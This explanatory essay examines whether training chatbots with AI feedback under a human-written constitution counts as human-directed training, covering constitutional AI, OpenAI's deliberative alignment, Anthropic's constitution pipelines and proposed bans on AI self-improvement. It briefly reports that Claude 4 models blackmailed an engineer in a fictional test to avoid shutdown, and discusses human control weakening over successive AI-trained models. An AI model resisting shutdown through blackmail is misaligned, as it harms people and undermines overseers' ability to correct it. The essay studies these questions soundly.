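# Does a human-written constitution make AI feedback human-directed training?

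## The claim that AI feedback is human-directed training

AI feedback is a way of training AI models in which one model judges the outputs of another. Developers use it in place of human raters or alongside them, and they usually give the judging model a written list of principles to apply. Because people write that list, some people describe the method as human training carried out with a machine's help, while others describe it as AI systems improving AI systems.

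Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. The model can then write fluently, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline to help with a burglary. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or scored outputs, which changes the model's numerical weights and so its behaviour.

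For some years the usual way to teach a model to behave well was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and each pick is a preference label. A separate preference model learns from these labels to score any response roughly as the raters would have. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give responses that score well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that this usually requires tens of thousands of human labels or more. They add that publishing the labels reveals little about the training's aims, because nobody can take in the combined effect of so many labels.

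In AI feedback, an AI model, called the judge or feedback model, reads the two responses and picks one, in place of a human labeler. The model whose weights change as a result is the trained model, and reinforcement learning on these labels is called RLAIF. RLAIF is attractive partly because it costs less. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that early studies found it did about as well as RLHF on benchmarks, or better, at a much lower cost.

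The constitution is a written list or document of principles that the judge applies and the trained model learns to follow. Under one principle from the 2022 paper, the judge chooses the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of machine-made data in this kind of training. A model specification, a developer's published document on how its models should behave, serves the same purpose. These documents now contain much more than lists of principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's include high-level objectives, prohibitions, strategies for resolving conflicts, and character traits such as curiosity and honesty.

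Who directs the training matters because several proposals would ban or monitor the use of AI to improve AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists, would forbid self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance". Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that US Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. A monitoring bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI-driven development work goes ahead without human review. If people direct the training by writing a constitution, AI feedback could fall outside such rules. Otherwise, the rules might cover a routine step in making chatbots.

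### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have defended the human-direction argument in full. One has to assemble it from the way developers and commentators describe the method, and it then runs roughly like this:

1. People write the principles.
2. People choose the judge.
3. People approve the training run.
4. Whoever does these three things directs the training, whatever carries it out.

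It follows that people direct the training, and that the judge is their instrument.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) comes closest to defending this claim. It proposes that the public draft AI constitutions, and argues that this would keep humans "in the loop" even if people don't review each output, because the system would be based on human judgment. But the scheme requires much more human work than the four premises do. The public's representatives would also build a growing body of case law, and developers would train new models on it. A company that writes its own constitution and then applies it only by machine would provide only part of that human work.

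Other papers supply only one premise of the argument, that humans write the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) grants that the AI has replaced human feedback with its own, but points to the "underlying human-written constitution". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same fact but emphasizes how limited the human role is, since human feedback enters only through the creation of the principles. Neither paper concludes who directs the training, let alone what a ban should cover.

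The case against this claim is just as incomplete. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a catalogue from the Center for AI Safety, lists the replacement of human feedback with AI feedback as a case of AI systems improving AI systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, classifies RLAIF as self-training, alongside other methods that can improve a model's capabilities in a "largely human unsupervised manner". Neither addresses whether a human-written constitution should change the classification, so the disagreement is mostly a difference in how papers classify the same procedure.

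### Why the fourth premise carries the weight

The first three premises are about who did what. Someone with access to a developer's records could check them, and one can grant all three for now. Nothing about direction follows from them alone, because only the fourth premise contains the word "directs". That premise is a claim about what direction consists of, and no record of a training run could confirm it.

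The claim has some merit. People often credit delegated work to the person who directed it, as when they say an architect designed a house though she laid no bricks. There is also a precedent in AI training. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from an AI preference model, not from a person watching the run. A machine-made reward therefore isn't enough to show that people aren't directing the training. If it were, RLHF wouldn't count as human-directed either, which would be odd for a process that begins with people comparing tens of thousands of answers by hand.

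That reply defeats one objection but doesn't establish the premise. The preference model in RLHF learned from human verdicts on particular responses, whereas an AI judge applying a constitution relies on a sentence or a document, perhaps a few worked examples, and whatever it learned in its own training.

Under the fourth premise, training counts as human-directed however vague the principles are. Suppose the whole constitution reads "prefer the better response", and people wrote it, chose the judge that will apply it and approved the run. By the premise, they direct this training as much as they would with a long, detailed constitution, although they have told the judge almost nothing. Or suppose people write "make the next model more capable", choose an AI research agent to do it and sign the approval, and the agent invents the data, the scoring and the tests. This training would also count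 as human-directed, so a ban on AI improving AI would not cover any case in which a person had written an instruction and signed an approval.

The premise leaves out discretion, the room a judge has to decide when the principles conflict or don't settle the case. Some discretion is unavoidable. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even human interpreters doing fairly routine work struggle to read natural-language rules consistently, and that applying rules to novel circumstances has long been controversial in law. A defender could repair the premise by saying that whoever does these three things and leaves the judge little enough discretion directs the training. This version is much more plausible, but it also makes the argument partly empirical, because it now depends on how much the judge decides.

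### Three senses of "human-directed"

One problem is that "human-directed" can mean at least three things, and the examples that make the argument sound right tend to shift between these meanings.

"Human-directed" can mean that people are responsible for the result. If a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay the medical bill, even though the owner did not choose what the dog did.

Human direction can mean that people had control, in the sense that they could have changed the result. A head teacher who can stop an exam or overturn any mark controls the marking, even in a year when she reads none of the papers.

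"Human-directed" can also refer to the content of the labels, and in that sense people's judgments determined them. Similarly, whoever writes the answer key to a multiple-choice test decides in advance how every answer will be marked, whether a clerk or a scanner does the counting.

An argument that AI feedback is human-directed can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A teacher might give an assistant a pile of essays to mark with the note "reward originality". She is responsible for the marks and can overturn them, but the assistant decides which essays count as original. The assistant and the scanner both work under a human's written instruction, but the scanner is only an instrument, while the assistant uses judgment. It is an open question which of the two the judge in AI feedback more closely resembles.

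*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that, for AI systems that do much of the work of improving their successors, the "degree and location of human involvement must be specified". Saying that humans were involved or in charge doesn't specify the degree or the location.

The human-direction argument has some evidence behind it on the question of control. One reason Bai and colleagues give for their method is that a developer can change the objective faster, without collecting new human labels. They did this when over-trained models had become too harsh in response to harmful prompts, rewriting some principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory answers. Behaviour seemed to improve when they inspected the responses, but they didn't measure the change. Salvaggio (2026) observes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in any self-improving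 loop something has to generate a signal and something has to change it. Under AI feedback, the judge generates the signal and people can change it by editing a text, which is probably easier than retraining a few hundred raters.

However, control can weaken over several rounds of training. *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, a research agenda, describes a sequence in which each AI shapes the training of the next. It warns that flaws in the early model could grow, and that the designers' understanding and control of the later ones could shrink. This could happen even if the wording of the principles stayed the same.

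The claim is harder to defend for the content of the feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes choosing the principles, which extends the designers' own judgment, from applying them. When a language model decides that a principle applies to an output, it supplies evidence, drawn from its pretraining data, about what the words mean and how people use them. On this account, the model makes most of the decisions about which outputs count as "harmful", even though the designers chose the word.

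Astral Codex Ten's popular essay *Constitutional AI* (2023) leads to much the same division between control and content. It asks whether the method is a kind of perpetual motion, since a model seems to be teaching itself more ethics than it began with. It answers that a language model already has a great deal of knowledge about ethics that doesn't govern its behaviour, and that the training connects the knowledge to the behaviour. Human designers make that connection, which supports the claim that humans control the training. But the knowledge was already in the model, which counts against the claim that they supply its content, unless someone shows that knowledge learned from human writing should be credited to the humans who set up the run.

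The same division appears in the technical literature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), sorts improvement loops by who validates the result. It describes a human as "on the loop" when an automatic signal scores the results while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. AI feedback with a human sign-off fits that description, which is about control. The survey also separates systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that rewrite their own criteria of improvement. A constitution that only people may amend keeps training nearer the fixed kind, which helps the human-direction argument (less so if the judge and the trained model share weights, because then the evaluator isn't very external). But the survey also describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment.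 If that is right, the judge's labels are substitutes for human judgments, and it is hard to maintain that they are human judgments themselves.

### Two phrases in the 2022 abstract

Both readings of the method go back to the paper that introduced it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic write in the abstract that they trained a harmless assistant "through self-improvement", with no human labels identifying harmful outputs. In the next sentence, they write that the "only human oversight" came from a list of rules or principles. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company's web page for the paper, repeats both phrases. A lawyer arguing that a ban on self-improvement covers the method could quote the first sentence, and the developer's lawyer could quote the second.

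The sentences don't contradict each other. "Self-improvement" describes where the labels came from, and "oversight" describes what people contributed. Both terms are a little loose. The judge in the main experiments was typically a separate pretrained model rather than the assistant being trained, so "self" is closer to a family of models than to a single one. And people did more than write principles. The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness, mixing 135,296 human-labelled comparisons with 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote the examples that showed the judge how to do the task and 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

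The abstract is accurate for harmlessness alone. Sixteen principles guided those 182,831 labels, and no person chose any of the labels. In terms of control, these short texts had wide influence, but they also left the model to decide the content of many labels with little written guidance.

The researchers' own account seems to support both views. They write that dropping human labels for harm brings the field closer to a "self-supervised approach to alignment", but a few lines later they say their ultimate goal is to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to remove it. They also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to train and deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed, which may then fail in unforeseen ways. The argument that AI feedback is human-directed is otherwise strong when "directed" means controlled,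 but this risk is a problem for it even in that sense, because the human raters whom the AI judge replaces also read the outputs.

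## How written principles are turned into training data

A written principle doesn't change a model's weights by itself. Training needs answers for the model to imitate or scores for it to raise, often hundreds of thousands of them, and a list of sixteen principles contains neither. In 2022, Bai and colleagues introduced constitutional AI, a procedure for producing those answers and scores from the principles. Developers have since changed the procedure in ways that matter to the argument over whether humans direct the training.

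The researchers started with an assistant they had trained by RLHF on human labels for helpfulness alone, so it typically gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They then trained a harmless version in two phases. In the supervised phase the model imitated corrected answers, and in the reinforcement phase it learned from scores.

### Critique and revision

The supervised phase has four steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

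1. *Sample.* The helpful assistant answers the question and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers made the advice up).
2. *Critique.* A program adds a request that the researchers wrote in advance, which tells the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
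3. *Revise.* A second ready-made request tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal trouble it could bring.
4. *Fine-tune.* The researchers attach the revised answer to the original question, leave out everything in between, and fine-tune a pretrained model on a large number of these pairs.

Each principle pairs a critique request with a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles, many very similar, and the program picked one at random for each round of revision. Every prompt went through four rounds, and the researchers included the revisions from all four in the training data. They also added the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary questions so that the model would stay useful.

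Drawing principles at random can give odd results. In a sample the researchers published, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. In its second critique, the model calls its own revised answer perfect. In its fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child. The program had presumably drawn the principle about children, and the last revision no longer mentions the law.

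The researchers also found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, although the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. Large models revised about as well without writing a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. But if inaccurate critiques regularly lead to good revisions, the written reasoning probably doesn't produce the revisions.

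### From a principle to a reward

In the reinforcement phase, the model from the supervised phase writes two responses to the same prompt. The program draws one principle from a second set of sixteen and builds a multiple-choice question around it. The question contains the conversation, the principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". The judge, usually a pretrained model, doesn't have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of the two options and rescale them to add up to one:

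$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

This number is a soft label, meaning it records how confident the judge was as well as which response won, whereas a hard label would record only the winner.

The wifi question serves as the example again, with invented responses and numbers from here on. Response A refuses, explains that breaking into a network is illegal, and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Response B also refuses, but calls the user a thief who ought to be ashamed. The program draws a real principle from the paper, under which the judge should choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The judge gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.15, with the rest spread over other text. The soft label for A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

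Drawing a different principle could produce a quite different label. Under one of the sixteen principles, the judge must pay close attention to whether each response encourages illegal or immoral activity. Neither response does, so the label might be near 0.5. Each label therefore applies one principle to one pair rather than the whole constitution, and the principles are combined only later, when a preference model is trained on all the labels. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from sixteen principles produced a notably more robust preference model than using the same one throughout.

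For the remaining steps they reused the procedure of their earlier RLHF work. In the usual form of RLHF, the preference model gives each response a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that A is the better response:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the preference model to make the following loss as small as possible:

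$$L = -\,p_A \log P(A \succ B) \;-\; (1 - p_A)\log\bigl(1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr)$$

If the preference model starts by scoring A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, the gap of 0.4 gives a predicted probability of 0.60 and a loss of about 0.59. The loss falls as the gap widens, reaching its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of about 1.39, where the prediction matches the label of 0.80. With a hard label of 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so the preference model would learn to treat a moderate preference as an overwhelming one. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones.

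The researchers also had the judge reason in writing before choosing, and used the helpful assistant as the judge because it writes better reasoning. The reasoning usually ends by naming a winner, which drives the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore clamped the labels, forcing them all into the range from 0.40 to 0.60. A label of 0.98 became 0.60, and the score gap the preference model was trained to produce shrank from about 3.9 to 0.4. Clamping let people exert a good deal of control over the judge's confidence without reading any labels, but it gave them almost no say over the content, since it left the judge's choice of winner alone.

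The last step is reinforcement learning against these scores. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started as. The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would learn to produce strange text that the preference model overrates, because a preference model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data.

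Suppose β is 0.1 and the trained model gives a plain, polite refusal to the wifi question. The refusal scores 1.5, and the trained model is about 7 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The logarithm of that ratio is about 2, so the penalty is 0.2 and 1.3 remains. A second refusal, which ends with effusive reassurance, scores 1.6, but the trained model is about 400 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. Its penalty is 0.6, which leaves 1.0, so the plain refusal ends up with the higher total.

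Bai and colleagues report that over-trained models added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts, although none of the principles includes that instruction. In this phase, only the judge has a principle in its prompt. The preference model learns from the judge's labels, and the trained model learns from the preference model's scores, so a habit can enter at either stage without anyone having written it down.

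### Who supplied what in 2022

The counts below come from Bai and colleagues, except for two totals. The total number of revisions is calculated from four per prompt, and the total for the final tests is the sum of two of their figures.

| Step | People supplied | AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 prompts | 140,335 prompts |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 prompts | None at this stage |
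| Critiques and revisions | 16 pairs of requests and some worked examples | The first answers, the critiques and about 731,000 revisions |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 16 principles and some worked examples | Both responses in each pair and 182,831 labels |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 labels | Both responses in each pair |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 491,142 meant to provoke harm and 474,300 asking for help |
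| Scores during reinforcement learning | None directly | Every score |
| Final tests | 18,409 comparisons | The responses |

AI supplied 57 percent of the comparisons that trained the preference model. People wrote only about 14 percent of the prompts for reinforcement learning. A model wrote the rest and also judged which responses were harmful.

The human labels for helpfulness also had some influence on the harmlessness data, because the helpful assistant trained on them wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions. It also served as the judge in the version with written reasoning. But the people who provided those labels were asked which response was more helpful, not which was less harmful.

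The worked examples in the judge's prompt come closer to human verdicts on harm. Each shows the judge a conversation, a principle and a pair of responses in the same format as the real task. For the version with written reasoning, people wrote the whole example by hand, including the reasoning. The examples explain the task, but they inevitably also show the judge what a good choice looks like. Bai and colleagues list both the examples and the principles as sources of human supervision. Although there are only a few examples, they probably support the argument for human direction better than the principles do, because people decided actual cases when writing them.

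People judged the results at the end of the process instead of reviewing each harmlessness label. Crowdworkers compared responses from 24 stages of training and rated the models trained with AI feedback more harmless than those trained with human labels for harm. The models trained with human labels did worse partly because the standard had changed, which made the comparison a little unfair. The crowdworkers who wrote those labels had often rewarded evasive answers because their instructions covered only harm, but the researchers told the later testers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one.

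### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

Constitutional AI never includes the constitution itself in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) treats this as a weakness, because the model has to infer the standard from examples of its use. OpenAI's alternative, announced in December 2024 and used for its o-series models, teaches the model the text of the company's safety policies. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trains them to recall and apply the policies there.

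OpenAI starts with a model trained for helpfulness, without any safety data. It gives the model prompts sorted by safety category, together with the policy for that category, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to refer to the policy without being given it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score new answers.

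In OpenAI's published example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed", recalls a rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. The rule came from the policy, but the model determined that it applied to a question about payment because the user wanted to hide from the police.

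As OpenAI describes the process, people don't see individual labels. The pipeline produces the data automatically, and OpenAI presents it as an advantage that nobody has to label answers or chains of thought. The human-written text reaches the trained model in fewer steps than in 2022, but the safety training no longer uses human verdicts on particular answers. The judge, a reward model, also has more influence than before because it both picks the examples that the trained model will imitate and scores that model's later answers. If it misreads a policy, the second stage is more likely to reinforce the mistake than to catch it.

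OpenAI has since added to the method and has not announced dropping it. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes techniques like deliberative alignment as helpful but "not a complete solution", since a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. It adds that personality, safety limits and the expression of uncertainty often need different techniques. The company wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers and tries to keep training recipes out of it, so the public can't tell from reading a sentence in it whether that sentence was ever used in a judge's prompt.

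One possible extension relies on much less text. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at OpenAI that added a small amount of synthetic conversation to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. Each conversation tested a trait such as truthfulness, openness to correction or concern for human welfare. The trained model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields. This was a research result, and they don't explain in their summary who or what graded the answers. But if the approach works at scale, people could change a model's behaviour in situations that no constitution mentions and no label covers. People would still choose the traits, but training would determine what those traits mean in each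 new field.

### How Anthropic uses its current constitution

Anthropic has handed more of the production of training data to its models than OpenAI has. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, whose named authors include several Claude models, that the document plays a "crucial role" in training. On publishing it, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to make several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude. The rankings descend directly from the preference labels of 2022. Anthropic did not say whether people look at individual rankings.

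Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to correct a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, after a judge had filtered out any in which the assistant misbehaved. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 percent. So even correct verdicts may determine rather little of what a model learns from them.

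Another dataset worked much better. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. To produce them, the researchers show Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries them. Claude lists the principles that seem relevant, proposes types of prompt for each, invents scenarios, and writes the prompts, then reviews and improves them. Claude then drafts an answer with part of the constitution in its instructions. A fresh instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section more closely.

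In 2022 the AI judge applied a sentence that a researcher had written. In this process, Claude derives the working principles from a longer document, which adds a step of AI interpretation between the human text and the training data. This slightly complicates the first premise of the human-direction argument, that people write the principles.

The final rewrite, in which an AI model (Claude) decided what the constitution required of a particular answer, mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues left it out, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests, compared with about 1 percent when they included it. When they instead left out the step that improved the prompts, the rate rose only to 2 percent, which was within the margin of error. But because the comparison removes the whole rewrite, it can't separate the effect of the constitution's wording from that of Claude's reading of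 it.

In a conversation that the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit above which automatic defences need human approval. Claude declines to name a number, proposes different levels of approval for different risks, and says that the operations team and the company's leaders should decide. A sensible person might have answered "20 percent, but not in a heat wave", but Claude chose the cautious answer as the one to learn from.

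Anthropic also trains on documents about the constitution, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude proposes about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, splits them into several thousand subtypes, and then writes, rewrites and scores the documents. One collection contained more than 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Reading it at an ordinary speed would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

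Kutasov and colleagues don't describe anyone reviewing this material item by item, but people had evidently read some of it. The instructions to Claude include a long list of complaints, for instance that too many prompts begin with "You are" and that the invented users give far more context than real people do. Someone noticed these faults in a sample and corrected them in bulk by editing the instructions. Bai and colleagues had the same kind of control when they rewrote a principle or clamped the labels.

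Anthropic has used these techniques, followed by reinforcement learning, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and that full alignment would also need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. So having a constitution doesn't guarantee that every reward in training follows from it.

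People still label some outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its passage on these workers gives no numbers, so it can't be used to make a table like the one for 2022 showing what share of the labels they supplied.

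Outside researchers have published pipelines that combine parts of both companies' methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, begins with documents that Claude wrote about a constitution. The researchers then have an open-weight OpenAI model answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, keep the answers that conform, and train on them with the instructions removed, much as in deliberative alignment. The last stage is 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude judge checks each answer against the constitution and sets the reward. Because the judge sets the reward directly instead of comparing pairs of answers to train a separate preference model, nobody has a finished set of preference labels to inspect before this stage begins.

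*Constitutional adapters* (2026) used one model, Claude Opus 5, to generate, rewrite and score its training data. The researchers ran the pipeline on Anthropic's constitution, which they put at 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. For comparison, they also ran it, with small changes, on a handbook about careful work that another Claude model had written and that contains no ethics. The pipeline turned both documents into training data, and no step required the text to have a human author.

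## Who writes the principles

The first premise of the human-direction argument is that people write the principles. The training pipelines work on any text, so whether this is true depends on the developer. It is largely true of the best-known documents, but models have begun to draft parts of them, and in one published method the judge model writes new principles for every case.

### Researchers and the public

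Bai and colleagues chose the 2022 principles themselves, in a way they call "fairly ad hoc", for research purposes, and thought a wider group should redo the work. They also argue that a developer can't avoid choosing some set of principles, even if it stays hidden. That is probably right, since the instructions that human raters follow in RLHF are also a set of principles. But it shows only that somebody has to choose a standard, not that people write it.

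*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that many of Anthropic's early principles draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Diplomats wrote the declaration in the 1940s, and Anthropic adapted its ideas for ranking chatbot answers. This hardly weakens the first premise, because humans wrote the declaration too.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public what principles an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast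 38,252 votes.

The researchers kept statements that won agreement across opinion groups, which Polis identifies from how people vote. Four researchers then turned these statements into principles. They merged similar ideas and reworded demands about what "the AI should" do as instructions telling a judge to choose one response over another.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When the researchers trained a model on each constitution, the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness.

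*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Requiring agreement across groups reduces the problem a little, but a view that is unpopular in every group still loses. The first premise, however, does not depend on whether the people are a thousand strangers or a few employees. People wrote, voted on and edited the statements, so this constitution satisfies the premise about as well as any could.

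### Claude's part in its own constitution

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a harder case. Askell and colleagues describe in unusual detail who did what, including what the Claude models named as authors contributed. Amanda Askell wrote most of the 84 pages and led several rounds of revision. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on the few things Claude must never do. Chris Olah drafted much of the discussion of what kind of entity Claude is. Sixteen named outsiders, including a Catholic bishop, sent detailed comments.

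The Claude models commented on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text." Askell and colleagues don't identify those passages or explain how heavily they rewrote them. A first draft influences a document beyond the wording that survives, because it sets the order of the points and the options under discussion, and editors often improve a paragraph they would never have written. Still, the human authors could discard any of the models' text, and they wrote most of the document themselves.

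At least one Claude model had already learned from an earlier text of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. The text wasn't in the instructions that Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. If Opus 4.5 or a model like it then commented on the constitution, a model trained on one version helped write the next. This is likely but not certain, because Askell and colleagues don't name the models that took part.

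Anthropic already asks current Claude models for their views on the constitution, wants more formal ways of doing so, and imagines a future version with contributions from the model that trains on it. A model's comments could help catch contradictions or unclear passages. Its approval is much less useful, because a model that learned its values from one version will probably like a similar next version even if they share the same faults.

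The human authors also left many rules unwritten. They say they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and in most cases want Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself. Under this approach, people supply the values and the reasons, and the model supplies many of the more specific rules.

The preface by Askell and colleagues was the same on Anthropic's website at the end of November 2026 as in January, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a new version.

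### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It says that anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. Changes usually come from public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, new safety policies or new products. The document typically describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave within about three months.

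OpenAI says that much of the writing consists of staff putting existing work on safety, policy and model behaviour into simpler and more consistent language. The person who writes a sentence is therefore often not the person who decided what it should require. OpenAI mentions only people as contributors of text, but some of them may have used a model for drafting, and by 2026 it would be a little surprising if nobody had.

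The public has had a smaller part in OpenAI's Spec than in the 2023 experiment, where votes selected the principles. OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for wider consultation. *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI's staff looked at the answers, decided what to change, and revised some passages where respondents disagreed.

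OpenAI released the latest revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as reorganised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the revision drops most of the rules about style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found that the sections on loving humanity and being curious were mostly gone. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

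Mowshowitz also noticed a change in the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The rule used to have "root" authority, meaning that neither developers nor users could override it. OpenAI moved it to the user level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the answer he got from a Claude model was that it would make no practical difference. The episode supports the argument that humans direct the training, as far as control goes, because people at OpenAI decided which principles to keep and how much authority each should have. It also supports it because an outsider could see the change and complain about it.

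### Standards that a model writes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduces self-principled critique tuning, which trains a judge to write its own principles for each case, so people write none of them. The judge reads a prompt and the responses, lists the principles that seem to matter, and uses them to criticise and score the responses. The researchers run it several times in parallel on the same case. Each run can produce different principles, and a vote over the scores sets the final reward. A second reward model can improve on the plain vote.

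The wifi question from the previous section illustrates this, again with invented details. One run of the judge might list legality and politeness, and prefer the refusal that suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Another might list legality and brevity, and prefer the short refusal that calls the user a thief. The vote produces a winner even though no human or machine has decided whether politeness or brevity should count.

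The researchers compared their judge, which has 27 billion weights, with models of up to 671 billion. Running the smaller judge more times improved the results more than using a bigger model did. A developer who wants better rewards therefore has a reason to generate more principles, and little reason to spend weeks writing good ones.

People still write the instruction for the judge to come up with principles. They also choose the preference-labeled examples used to tune it, and training rewards the judge when its scores agree with the labels. Some of the labels came from people and others from AI models. If "the principles" means the standards the judge applies, the first premise is false of this method.

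*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works in the opposite direction from constitutional AI, starting with preference labels and inferring the principles. A language model looks at pairs of responses and proposes principles that might explain why one won. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the labels and discards those that do badly. The aim is to find the constitution *c* that solves

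$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c}\,\bigl\{\,\text{agreement}\bigl(p_o,\; p_M(c)\bigr) \;:\; |c| \le n \,\bigr\}$$

where *p*ₒ stands for the original labels, *p*_M(*c*) for the labels that a model *M* gives when it follows *c*, and *n* for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of labels that match. If there are 1,000 comparisons and a five-principle constitution leads the model to the original choice in 780 of them, agreement is 78 percent.

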